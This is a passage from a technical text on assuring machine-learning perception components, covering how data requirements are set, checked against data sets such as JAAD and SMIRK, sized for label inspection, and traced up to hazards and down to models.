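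The wildfire team's written reasons are easier for an outsider to examine, because a reader can disagree with each one. Neither method tests whether data that meet the requirements lead to a good model. To test this, a team could collect a small data set that only just meets its draft requirements, train ten models on it with different random seeds, and report how many satisfy the ML safety requirements and how badly the worst one fails. One success would show that the data set can produce a good model. Ten successes out of ten would suggest, at 95% confidence, that at least 74% of training runs succeed. This second result is more useful, but it depends on the test data covering the conditions that matter.

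Such an experiment costs money, and the team has to run it before choosing its final model. A prototype would still expose requirements that are far too loose.

### Repairing the requirements after a failure

A common defence of AMLAS is that nobody has to get the data requirements right first time, because the team can go back and change them after a failed test. REAL makes this loop the centre of the process. It starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

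*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for the assumptions about the environment, *S* for the system as built, including its training data, and *R* for the requirements. The formula means that if the assumptions hold, the system satisfies the requirements. A search program generates scenarios and looks for ones in which the system violates the requirements. Engineers discard any that fall outside the intended conditions, group the rest by cause and decide what to change. In the braking example, one named obstacle to detection was "the pedestrian is too small in the image", and the 1,000 images of children were one response to it.

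The team can change *S*, for example by adding data or braking earlier. It can also make *R* more precise or narrow *D*. Narrowing the assumptions is sometimes right, as when the wildfire team excluded cities. It is also the easiest option, because declaring a failure out of scope removes it from the record. The researchers treated 50% fog as a condition the car should handle and extreme fog as a sign that they had set its limits too loosely. Somebody responsible for the whole vehicle should approve that boundary, since drivers will meet both kinds of fog.

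The researchers acknowledge that the loop may never end, because a repair can cause new failures. When they changed the model and its thresholds to detect more children, the car braked unnecessarily more often. They grouped the failures by hand, involved no outside stakeholders and did not compare REAL with another process. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can work on a simple case, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

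Repeated repair also makes a pass in independent testing weaker evidence that a model is safe. Hawkins and colleagues warn in the AMLAS guidance that developers who see a failing image can train a model to get that image right without fixing the wider class of failure. EASA's guidance suggests that a team may have to collect new verification data for each round, but even then, each attempt gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model that is not good enough has a 10% chance of passing. If a team submits ten such models, each with new test data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The safety case should therefore report how many models failed verification before the one that passed.

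Verification also has the same gaps as the data requirements if both rely on the same list of conditions. The wildfire testers found the urban problem because the table of land types they shared with the developers included cities. The search program in REAL explores only the kinds of scenario that its users have described. Neither approach would be likely to reveal that a detector depends on white road markings unless somebody had thought to vary the markings.

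In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still considered it an open question how to justify AMLAS's four properties (relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance) from a safety perspective. Experiments like the one with child pedestrians can help to justify individual requirements, but they cannot establish that the requirements for all four properties together cover everything important.

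## Checking a data set against its requirements

A team can check whether its data meet its listed requirements even if it can't show that the list is complete. The wording of the requirements largely determines how conclusive the check is.

Software engineers call a requirement verifiable if a finite and affordable process can show that the product meets it. *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008) takes this definition from IEEE 830, a recommended practice for writing software requirements, which also calls for each requirement to have only one interpretation. For example, an engineer can verify that a garage door stops within a quarter of a second by pushing a dummy under it and timing the door, but would have to define "pleasant to use" before verifying that the door is.

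Some data requirements are as easy to check as the door's stopping time, and others are closer to "pleasant to use":

| Requirement | Who or what can check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is 1,280 by 960 pixels | A program | The image files |
| No physical stop sign appears in both the training and the test data | A program | A record of which images show the same sign |
| Equal numbers of each road sign (DR4) | A program | Correct class labels |
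| At least 50 images in heavy rain | A program | A definition of heavy rain and a correct weather tag on each image |
| Each box contains the whole stop sign (DR3) | People inspecting a random sample | A tolerable error rate |
| Images are "sufficiently representative" of the car's camera (DR1) | Experts | An argument that other experts accept |

A team can often make a requirement easier to check by rewriting it. If DR1 specified a focal length and compression settings, for example, a program could check most of it. But a program that counts labels or tags also counts incorrect ones, so someone still has to inspect a sample.

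### What AMLAS requires of the check

In Activity 8 of AMLAS, the team checks its three data sets against the data requirements and records the results. For relevance, Hawkins and colleagues want the team to examine how its samples differ from the real environment and to justify each step in collecting and processing them. A team that uses data from US hospitals for a British system, for example, should state how patients, policies and equipment differ. For completeness, the team searches systematically for conditions that the data do not cover. For balance, it counts samples by class and by feature.

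Evidence of accuracy can come from the way people made the labels, from experts who inspect a subset, or from several independent sources. In one example, a program alters MRI images to imitate patients lying at different angles in the scanner. A clinician then checks a random sample to confirm that the altered images are still believable.

A data set does not have to pass every check. If it falls short, the team can justify the discrepancy in writing, and Hawkins and colleagues accept cost and practicality as reasons why data may not be ideal. This is sensible for scenes that nobody can safely film. But the guidance sets no limit on the number of discrepancies, so a data set could fail most of its requirements and still be used if the team justified each failure. A justification is more convincing if it names the condition missing from the data and gives test results for the model under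 that condition.

### The 2020 audit of JAAD

Gauerhof and colleagues trained an experimental pedestrian detector on the public JAAD data set and then checked the data against their requirements RQ4 to RQ17. The self-driving car in their example must stop at pedestrian crossings in the UK, in daylight and varying weather. JAAD's videos come from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe, and 25 of the videos show designated crossings.

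| Requirement, in short | What they found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4: a road seen from a vehicle | No fault named | Not met (judged together with RQ5) |
| RQ5: crossings of a type found in the UK | No UK recordings; no pelican crossings, which have push-button signals | Not met |
| RQ6: pedestrians of a type that may use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, no variety of skin colour, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets | Not met |
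| RQ7: format representative of the car's sensors | Compatible resolution | Met |
| RQ8: representative sensor position | Camera below the rear-view mirror instead of above it | Met |
| RQ9: sufficient range of environmental factors | Rain and snow, but no fog, no sunset and no variation in the sun's position | Met for some factors only |
| RQ10: sufficient range of pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, and groups of up to 11, but nobody running | Met for some features only |
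| RQ11: sufficient range of distances | Most pedestrians very close, although the car has to decide at 50 metres or more | Not met |
| RQ12: sufficient range of occlusion | Some people partly hidden by gates or cars | No clear verdict; they suggest adding more |
| RQ13: sufficient examples of system failures | None | Not met |
| RQ14–16: correct labels and boxes | No information on how anybody checked the boxes | Undetermined |
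| RQ17: comparable numbers for each class and feature | No information on the numbers, and no control over them | Undetermined |

The audit found that the JAAD data set lacked fog and distant pedestrians, gaps that a team looking only at the detector's average score could easily have missed. The auditors were not surprised to conclude that JAAD was insufficient for their car, but they still considered public data sets useful for exploring and refining requirements.

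Several verdicts are disputable. For example, RQ4 is judged unmet only because it shares a paragraph with RQ5, but a video filmed from a car almost certainly shows a road from a vehicle's perspective.

RQ5 and RQ6 restrict what may appear in the data, but Gauerhof and colleagues judge that JAAD fails both because of what it lacks. As worded, RQ5 requires only that the crossings included in the samples be of a UK type, so a North American crossing would violate it but the absence of pelican crossings does not. Everybody in JAAD could presumably use a crossing in the UK, so the data meet RQ6 as written. The lack of umbrellas should be assessed under RQ10, the completeness requirement for pedestrians. A second auditor could reach the opposite verdict on RQ6 from the same videos, so RQ6 does not have the single interpretation that IEEE 830 calls for.

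The pass on RQ7 is doubtful for another reason. Gauerhof and colleagues introduced this requirement because lenses differ, but they compared only the resolution. Later in the paper, when discussing the detector's robustness to component failures, they mention that the JAAD videos came from consumer cameras, not the kind of sensor autonomous vehicles normally use. The car also has a stereo camera, which takes two images at once. JAAD's documentation describes the cameras, so a team could buy the same models, photograph a test chart with them and with the car's camera, and measure the differences.

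The check relied on JAAD's documentation, which gave too little information to assess RQ14 to RQ17. Because the videos and labels are public, counting the labels could have tested RQ17, at least for the features that JAAD records, and redrawing the boxes on a random sample of images could have tested RQ14 to RQ16.

### The word "sufficient"

All five completeness requirements, RQ9 to RQ13, call for a "sufficient range" of something. Nobody can write a program to check this. Two experts may also disagree about whether rain and snow without fog are enough, because the wording allows either answer.

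Gauerhof and colleagues propose using the detector's performance to settle such cases. If the detector does worse on groups of people than on individuals, the data set needs more images of groups. This gives "sufficient" a meaning related to safety, but the team has to train a detector before it can judge the data and needs enough test images of groups to notice the difference.

Broad categories can also make a data set's range look wider than it is. JAAD is counted as covering snow under RQ9, but Gauerhof and colleagues point out that its snow is only lying on the ground, not falling. Stefani and colleagues warn, in their work on aircraft collision avoidance, that grouping conditions must not hide distinctions that matter for safety. The tag "snow" hides such a distinction, between snow on the ground and falling snow.

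The detector's results show why distance and occlusion need to be specified in numbers. The table gives the log-average miss rate. Testers vary the detector's threshold and average the share of pedestrians it misses over a range of false-alarm rates. A lower rate is better.

| Height of the pedestrian in the image | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 47% | 54% | 62% |
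| 75–100 pixels | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 400–600 pixels | 11% | 21% | 31% |

These results are from 2020 and for a small network, so they don't indicate what detectors can do now. They show how much an overall figure (29% for everyone taller than 50 pixels) depends on the mix of pedestrian sizes. A detector looks better on a data set with mostly nearby pedestrians than on one with mostly distant pedestrians.

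The table also has no row for pedestrians at 50 metres, the most important distance because the car must decide there whether to stop. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is only 34 pixels high at that distance. The table's smallest height range, 50 to 75 pixels, corresponds to about 23 to 34 metres. The shortage of distant pedestrians therefore affects testing as well as training.

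In the snow scenes, the detector missed fewer of the smallest fully visible pedestrians (39% instead of 47%), perhaps because people stand out better against white ground. Falling snow could well have the opposite effect, and a team that relied on the "snow" results would not detect it.

### SMIRK: specific wording and automated tests

The team behind the simulated braking system SMIRK adapted the same requirements two years later for a much simpler world. As *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes it, the ODD consists of single-lane asphalt roads through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, the car drives at up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian is present, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The project's page, RISE's *SMIRK*, prohibits any use in real vehicles. (RISE is the Swedish research institute that maintains the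 system.)

The team deliberately replaced "sufficient" with more specific wording:

| Subject | Requirement for the self-driving car (2020) | Requirement for SMIRK (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sufficient range within the ODD | Complete range within the ODD |
| Pedestrians | Sufficient range within the ODD | All types in the ODD, at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h, from all angles |
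| Distance | Sufficient range, up to what the decision software requires | All distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Occlusion | Sufficient range of levels | "Different levels" |
| System failures | Sufficient range of examples | "A range of examples" |

The requirement for distance improved most, because a program can now check it. The last two requirements are no easier to verify, since just two levels of occlusion would satisfy "different levels". "Complete range" is practical only because the ODD has one kind of weather and one position of the sun, and the same wording would be impossible to meet for a real car.

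The team generated its data with scripts. For each of eight human figures, it ran 616 scenarios:

- The figure crosses from the left at one of 4 speeds and 7 angles, starting at one of 10 distances: 280 scenarios.
- The figure crosses from the right with the same choices: 280 scenarios.
- The figure walks towards the car at one of 4 speeds and 7 sideways positions: 28 scenarios.
- The figure walks away from the car with the same choices: 28 scenarios.

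The data set has 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. Another 100 show cones, spheres and other simple shapes that should not make the car brake. The scripts saved ten images a second.

To check the data set, the team used Great Expectations, an open-source program that tests data against written rules. Some simple rules require every image to have the camera's dimensions and every box to lie inside its image. Others require enough pedestrians at different distances and positions in the picture. Where a rule was hard to write, the team compared new images with a set it already trusted. A night-time image, for example, would have very different colours from the rest. This comparison can't reveal faults in the trusted set itself.

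To check relevance, the team reviewed the scripts and a sample of the images. It considered the labels accurate because the simulator produced them, but it also inspected a sample. Labels that are correct to the pixel can still be misleading. In one published example, a single pixel of the pedestrian, well below the visible arm, probably made the labelled box far taller than the part anyone would notice. The detector drew a smaller box around the visible part, which was counted as a false positive because its overlap with the labelled box was only 0.3. The label met both of the team's requirements on box size.

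### Three gaps in SMIRK's coverage

Readers can check SMIRK's coverage by hand because the lists are published, which is a good argument for publishing them. The scripts use pedestrian speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. The requirement covers paces "from standing still" to 15 km/h, but the data include no stationary pedestrians and the top speed is 14.4 km/h. As evidence that the data met this requirement, the team cited the variety of box shapes, which suggests that arms and legs are in different positions. Checking the list of speeds would have been more reliable. The missing speeds probably did little harm, since the detector processes one image at a time and cannot measure speed.

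The three data sets include "all types of pedestrians" only when taken together. The child and the road worker appear only in the verification data. The team kept each figure in a single set because the images vary so little that reusing a figure from training would have made the tests too easy. With only eight figures, the team could not keep the sets separate and also include every type in each. A larger catalogue with several children would have solved the problem.

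The third gap is in the scenarios for testing the whole braking system. The team reports that 25 scenarios with pedestrians cover every pair of values from six parameters, but this would take at least 30 scenarios. The pedestrian's appearance has six possible values and direction has five, which makes 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. The published list covers 21 of the 30.

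The nine missing pairs all involve a pedestrian moving straight towards the car or straight away from it. In the only scenario where somebody moves straight towards the car, a woman starts 20 metres away and runs. It ended in a collision at almost full speed. She and the car were approaching each other at about 19 metres per second, which left the car roughly a second to react, so the detector was probably not to blame. Still, no scenario tests whether the system would do better with a child, or with somebody who walks towards the car from further away.

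The 13 scenarios with simple shapes have a similar gap. The team lists "stationary" as a speed and "on the road" as a starting point, but neither appears in the published scenarios. They therefore omit a traffic cone standing in the middle of the road, which is one of the more likely causes of needless braking. This may be because the simulator allowed fewer settings for shapes than for people. A short program that counted the pairs in the finished list would have found both gaps.

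### Which data set has to meet which requirement

SMIRK's missing child raises the question of whether each data set has to meet every requirement. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues wanted the team to show that the data in all three sets met the data requirements, but they defined completeness and accuracy requirements as applying to the *development* data. The 2025 description of AMLAS is clearer about the verification data, which must be accurate and relevant but doesn't have to be balanced or complete.

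| Property | Development data | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Required | Required | Required |
| Accuracy | Required | Required | Required |
| Completeness | Required | No exemption stated | Not required |
| Balance | Required | No exemption stated | Not required |

On this reading, SMIRK includes children in the wrong data set, because they appear only in the set that may be incomplete and not in the one that should be complete.

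The exemption makes sense because verification data are supposed to contain unusually many difficult cases. But the 2025 safety argument template has a single claim that all three generated data sets meet the completeness requirements. A team that followed the template literally would have to make this claim about its verification data, even though the text doesn't require it. The simplest fix is to name the data set in each requirement, as in "The *development data* shall include children at distances from 10 to 100 metres."

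A team also needs a way to tell whether its verification data are difficult enough. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow one from software testing, where a good test case is one likely to reveal a fault. The team measures how many combinations of conditions its test data cover, adds images for the missing ones, and runs the model again. If the model's performance drops, the new images were worth adding. The team then repeats the process with another measure, such as sensitivity to noise. Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks, and both did worse on the extended test data.

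Measured performance can also drop because an image is wrongly labelled or comes from outside the ODD. The team should therefore check new images for relevance and accuracy before it runs the model on them. It should also check the combinations, because the coverage measure can include unlikely ones. Sahu and Carlan give the example of a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow.

### How many labels to inspect

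AMLAS suggests that experts check random samples but does not specify how many. The stop sign team and the SMIRK team both inspected samples without publishing the sample sizes, so a reader can't tell how much evidence the inspections provide.

The size follows from the error rate the team can tolerate. A requirement that *all* labels be correct, such as RQ16, leaves no room for error, and no sample can prove that it holds. Suppose the team instead requires that fewer than 1% of labels be wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, the probability of drawing *n* labels at random and finding no error would be 0.99ⁿ (for a large data set). The team wants this to be at most 5%:

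*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

If a reviewer checks 299 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the result supports a label error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The size of the data set hardly affects how many labels the reviewer must check, so 299 are enough for 20,000 images or 20 million.

This plan has a drawback, which is that it often rejects good data. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, the data meet the requirement, but the inspectors will find at least one error in 78% of samples. A larger sample with a few permitted errors is fairer:

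| Labels inspected | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | If 0.5% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 46% | 99% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it finds one error in the first 299 labels and then decides to continue to 473, data with 1% wrong labels get a second chance to pass, and their probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

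Inspectors make mistakes too. If they overlook one wrong label in five, the team needs 373 labels without a detected error instead of 299.

When a data set comes from video, an inspector can easily sample many frames but few independent labels. For example, a data set might have 60 frames of each of 200 stop signs, and an inspector might check all 300 frames of five signs because it is convenient to open only five videos. But if a labeller misjudged a sign in one frame, the labels in the next 59 are probably wrong too, especially if a program copied the box from frame to frame. In the worst case, the inspector has made only five independent checks. Even if all five signs are labelled correctly, up to 45% of the signs in the data set could have errors, at 95% confidence.

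Drawing 299 frames at random from all 12,000 avoids this problem, and the 1% limit then holds for the labels in this data set even though many of them are related. But the errors could still be concentrated in a few signs, since 1% of 12,000 labels is 120, which is every frame of two signs. To limit the share of signs with bad labels, the team would have to sample signs, and with only 200 of them, it might as well check at least one frame of each. Related frames also make the result a weaker guide to how well the same labellers will do on new videos.

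Inspectors cannot find unlabelled people or signs by sampling labels, so they have to sample images and search each one for missing boxes. They also need separate samples for the conditions that matter most. If 1% of the images show heavy rain, a random sample of 299 will contain about three such images, too few to judge the labels in heavy rain.

### Programs that look for wrong labels

Random inspection is inefficient when errors are rare, because people spend most of their time confirming correct labels. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find suspicious labels first. The method picks out disagreements between the labels and the output of an ordinary detector. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then checks whether each disputed label is wrong. They tried the method on two public collections of driving images, KITTI and nuImages,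 and on copies with planted errors. In KITTI, which researchers have used for many years, it found 39 previously unknown errors.

Planting errors is useful for any team, because the share that the method finds gives an estimate of how many real errors it misses. Without such an estimate, a team can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The method also depends on the detector disagreeing with the label. If the labellers made the same mistake everywhere, a detector trained on their labels would probably agree with them. The rules behind the satellite wildfire detector may have made this kind of mistake with hot roofs in cities. A team could use the program to find and correct errors, then draw a fresh random sample to estimate how many remain.

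### Coverage measures and the tags behind them

Other recent work measures whether the data cover the conditions of use. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), which concerns programs that plan a vehicle's route, describes two measures that De Gelder and others developed for automated driving. The first is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits the team's catalogue of scenarios. This second measure is less common, but it can reveal gaps in the catalogue. If 600 of 10,000 recordings fit no category, someone should watch them, because they may show a kind of scene missing from the catalogue.

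Stefani and colleagues propose that teams checking aviation data first establish that the data are representative, and only then check that they include all the required combinations. Their reason is that repairing the distribution means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier completeness check. But if completeness only means having at least one sample for each combination, the earlier check still holds, since adding data never removes a combination. A more serious problem is that adding data to fill in missing combinations can make the data set unrepresentative. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show heavy rain, matching its real frequency. If the team adds 300 heavy-rain images to cover missing combinations, the share of heavy rain rises from 1% to 3.9%, and the team has to check representativeness again. It could end up repeating the two checks indefinitely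 unless it allows a tolerance or keeps the extra images in a separate set.

All these measures require a record of what each image shows, and few teams can afford to have people tag hundreds of thousands of images. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models could do the tagging. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, such as types of road marking, weather and worn signs, and had four models identify what each image showed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right concept in 73% of images, GPT-4o in 72%, and Molmo-72B, a smaller open model, in 45%.

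The instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o found 40% when it received all 232 concepts in a single list. In the same comparison, it found 73% when the researchers divided the task among five "experts", each with a topic such as signs or weather and detailed steps to follow. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered the score to 36%.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car that must recognise by itself when it is leaving its ODD, but good enough for checking data offline under human supervision. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested and may well do better. But the researchers chose images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight, so a team's own images could be harder for a model.

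False tags could not be measured on these images because each image had only one recorded concept, even if it showed several. On another data set with fewer and more common concepts, GPT-4o's precision was 82%. For a completeness requirement, false tags are more dangerous than missed ones. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 images show heavy rain. A model that finds 73% of them and wrongly tags 0.5% of the others would tag about 15 images correctly and 50 incorrectly. The total of about 65 tags would appear to meet a requirement for at least 50 images in heavy rain.

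If people check the 65 tagged images, which takes a few minutes, they will find the 15 real ones. The team will then collect 35 more, slightly more than it needs, and will not overlook any gap in the data set.

Missed tags matter more when a requirement excludes something. If 400 images show North American crossings and the tagging model finds 73% of them, 108 will remain in a data set that should contain only British crossings, and checking the tagged images will not reveal them. For such requirements, people must also inspect a random sample of the untagged images.

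## Tracing data requirements up to hazards and down to the model

After a data set passes its checks, a safety team still has to explain why each requirement was needed and how the data affected the model. Engineers who build ordinary safety software do this through traceability, recording links from each requirement up to its source and down to whatever satisfies it.

The links run in both directions and connect every low-level requirement to a source and every piece of code to a requirement. The drone team, for example, could trace its function TrafficDetection up through LLR-001 to the system requirement to detect traffic.

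Missing links point to mistakes. If no function in the garage door's software is linked to the requirement to stop within a quarter of a second, the programmers have probably forgotten that requirement. If a function restarts the door after a power cut and no requirement is linked to it, somebody has added behaviour that the hazard analysis may not cover. If the stopping limit later changes to a fifth of a second, an engineer can use the links to list the functions and tests that need to be checked again.

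### Training data in place of low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore tried to carry this scheme over to ML in 2019. Since the training data largely determine what a model does, they argue, the data take the place of low-level requirements and deserve the same scrutiny. They started from seven qualities that DO-178C expects of low-level requirements and named nine areas in which a team needs confidence in its data. Three of the nine appear unchanged from ordinary software:

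| Quality of a low-level requirement | Matching areas of confidence in the data |
|---|---|
| Complies with the high-level requirements | Sufficient; covers both normal and abnormal conditions |
| Accurate and consistent | Correct in form and meaning; self-consistent |
| Compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer |
| Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Conforms to standards | Conforms to standards |
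| Traceable | Relates to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Algorithmically correct | Relates to that intent; free of bias; correct in form and meaning |

They conclude that the nine areas are necessary because the table lists at least one area for each quality. But six of the nine would cover all seven qualities, and freedom from bias is one of the areas a team could drop.

Banks and Ashmore give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to recognise when it has landed on an unprepared strip. A neural network receives accelerations, airspeed and height from a laser altimeter, and classifies the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground can produce almost the same readings as flight, partly because reflections disturb the altimeter. The data then contain near-identical samples with different labels. Banks and Ashmore suggest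 that the team may have to add a sensor, so a fault in the data can require a change to the system's design.

Traceability depends on one area in the table, which is that the data relate to the intent of the high-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore consider this straightforward for recorded data, apart from unusual samples. However, every recording of a real landing relates to a requirement to detect landings, so this link does not distinguish one recording from another. If somebody deleted LLR-001, a reviewer could point to the function it had justified, but nobody could point to the part of the model justified by one landing out of 10,000.

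A low-level requirement also covers every input it describes. For example, a rule that rejects readings outside a safe range applies to all such readings, including those nobody has thought of. A training example describes only one input, and the trained model may still get it wrong. Developers may accept a model that misclassifies one training image in fifty, even though a programmer who ignored one requirement in fifty would have created defects.

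Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that the learning algorithm and the structure of the network affect the result too. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, separate these influences. Their working group, drawn mainly from aviation, rail and car companies, describes three sources of error:

- **Approximation error:** no model of the chosen type can represent the ideal function exactly.
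- **Estimation error:** the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs.
- **Optimisation error:** the training program settles on a worse model than the best one available for those data.

Only estimation error comes from the data. If a network halves the resolution of every image before processing it, a stop sign nine pixels wide shrinks to four or five, and extra photographs may not help. An engineer who traced the resulting misses to the data requirements would be wrong, because the lower resolution caused them. Treating data as low-level requirements justifies inspecting the data carefully, but it does not link requirements to behaviour the way a programmer's code does.

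### From a failure rate per hour to recall and precision

Tracing upwards looks more promising, because people write every requirement between the hazard and the data. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows one such chain for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A learned model finds the lane markings in the camera's images.

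| Level | Requirements, in short |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; no extrapolation of old markings for longer than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
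| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared error below 0.66 metres |

A table in the paper links each requirement to the one above it and cites a labelled reason in the text. This is better than a tick alone, because a reader can disagree with the reason. The calculations behind the numbers are harder to follow, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work.

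For the accuracy figure, they assume that failures tend to persist, with the probability of failure growing by 5% from one frame to the next. The probability of failing throughout 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the initial error rate *p* must then be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They don't print the equation, but this one reproduces their figure:

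*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The factors are supposed to be probabilities, but from the 76th frame onwards they are greater than 1, and the last is more than 27. If every factor is capped at 1, the same equation gives a *p* of about 0.24, or an accuracy of 0.76. The calculation therefore doesn't support an accuracy of 0.973. The capped version doesn't show that 0.76 would be safe either, because its result depends heavily on the assumed 5% growth rate.

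The limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ also needs an explanation. The numbers in the paper imply about 100 frames a second, so an hour contains roughly 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each stretch may fail with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total failure rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 300 times the perception system's budget.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then choose 0.889 instead of 0.973, which permits four times as many errors. They attribute this to "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" but do not state what the mitigations are or how much each contributes. For this link, their table refers to a reason labelled J1 in the section on model requirements, but the only J1 in the text is in the previous section, beside a remark about a different requirement.

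Recall and precision are supposed to follow from two limits. Errors of either kind may affect at most 0.027 of frames, and frames without a detection may make up at most 0.798. The second figure matches 0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats 94 consecutive frames as independent, although the accuracy calculation assumed that failures persist. Taken at face value, the two limits allow these worst cases:

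- If all the errors are misses, true positives make up 1 − 0.798 = 0.202 of frames, and recall is 0.202 ÷ (0.202 + 0.027) = 0.882.
- If all the errors are false alarms, true positives make up 1 − 0.798 − 0.027 = 0.175, and precision is 0.175 ÷ (0.175 + 0.027) = 0.866.

The published thresholds, 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision, are stricter, so they must depend on something the paper leaves out. Yet a detector can meet them and still exceed the 0.027 limit. If every frame shows a marking, a detector that just meets both thresholds makes errors in about 9% of frames.

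The last model requirement mixes units, since mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the root-mean-square error could be 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. Keeping the root-mean-square error below 0.66 metres would require a limit of about 0.44 square metres. Even then, the error on individual frames could be much larger than the average.

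The chain still has some use despite these problems. Readers can find them because the paper links its numbers, whereas the stop sign example gives hardly any calculation to check. Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that some failures will always recur when a particular input appears. They want the team to eliminate these failures during development and to repeat the safety process whenever validation reveals one.

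Shahbeigi and colleagues leave deriving data requirements to future work and assume that the data set has already been collected under rigorous safety requirements. They do provide a possible starting point by dividing the ODD into "partial operational domains", such as driving in sunshine and driving in rain, and attaching each performance requirement to the domains in which it must hold. A team could then require enough images from every domain attached to the recall requirement. Conditions that the team considers irrelevant, perhaps air temperature, stay in the record with a tag. If the camera later mists up on cold mornings, an engineer can see that the team considered temperature and left it out.

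### SMIRK's matrix

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* covers the step missing from the lane-centring study. It provides a matrix with 12 ML safety requirements as rows and 19 data requirements as columns. A cross means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the safety requirement.

The most general safety requirement is that the detector shall identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The matrix links it to 18 of the 19 data requirements. If the team raised the four seconds to six, a car travelling at its top speed of 70 km/h would have to recognise a stationary pedestrian about 117 metres away, beyond the 100 metres that the data cover. An engineer using the matrix would then have to review all 18 linked data requirements, although only the one on distance clearly needs a new number.

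Four robustness requirements, covering the ODD as a whole and a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance, have identical rows. An engineer tracing a change to the size requirement would therefore reach the same seven data requirements as for a change to the pose requirement.

Other rows differ in ways that are hard to justify. The limit on missed pedestrians has a single cross, for the requirement to include all types of pedestrian. The accuracy target has crosses for walking pace, viewing angle, distance, occlusion and system failures, but not for types of pedestrian. Both measures get worse when the detector misses somebody, whether because the person is a child or because they are far away.

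The matrix links one safety requirement to no data requirement. It requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector shall not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. The testers could check this only because the images came from video at ten frames a second and they knew the order. A data set of shuffled photographs could meet all the written data requirements and still make the test impossible. The missing link in the matrix should therefore have prompted the team to add another data requirement.

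It also lacks a column for one of the team's 20 data requirements, that the data shall contain both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without pedestrians. This omission matters for the 93% accuracy target, which the team took from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The detector scored 96.1% on the verification data, or 94.4% with the second model that rejects unfamiliar objects. These results meet the target, but they don't establish that 93% is safe enough.

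The team calculated these scores by dividing correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. If half the images had shown no pedestrian, it would have scored about 50% and failed. The share of negative examples therefore affects whether the detector meets its target, but the only data requirement about them is missing from the matrix.

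The testers also made a smaller labeling error. They tested the detector separately on partly hidden pedestrians but tagged this test with the data requirement on viewing angles instead of the one on occlusion. Anyone searching for the occlusion requirement's identifier would miss these results, which were the weakest of any group. On the internal test data, the detector found 78% of these pedestrians, compared with 99.9% overall.

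### What a link should record

A cross in a matrix records that somebody thought two requirements were related. To check the relation or update it, an engineer needs the reason and the circumstances in which it holds. For the distance requirement suggested earlier for the stop sign data, a fuller record might look like this (the version numbers and results are invented):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
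| Data requirement | The development data shall include stop signs at distances up to 80 metres |
| Source | SR1, version 3 |
| Reason | The car must detect signs at this distance to stop safely |
| Origin of the number | Maximum speed and worst-case braking, calculation 14 |
| Assumptions | Camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels |
| Data and check | Development set, version 7; 2,100 images at 60 to 80 metres |
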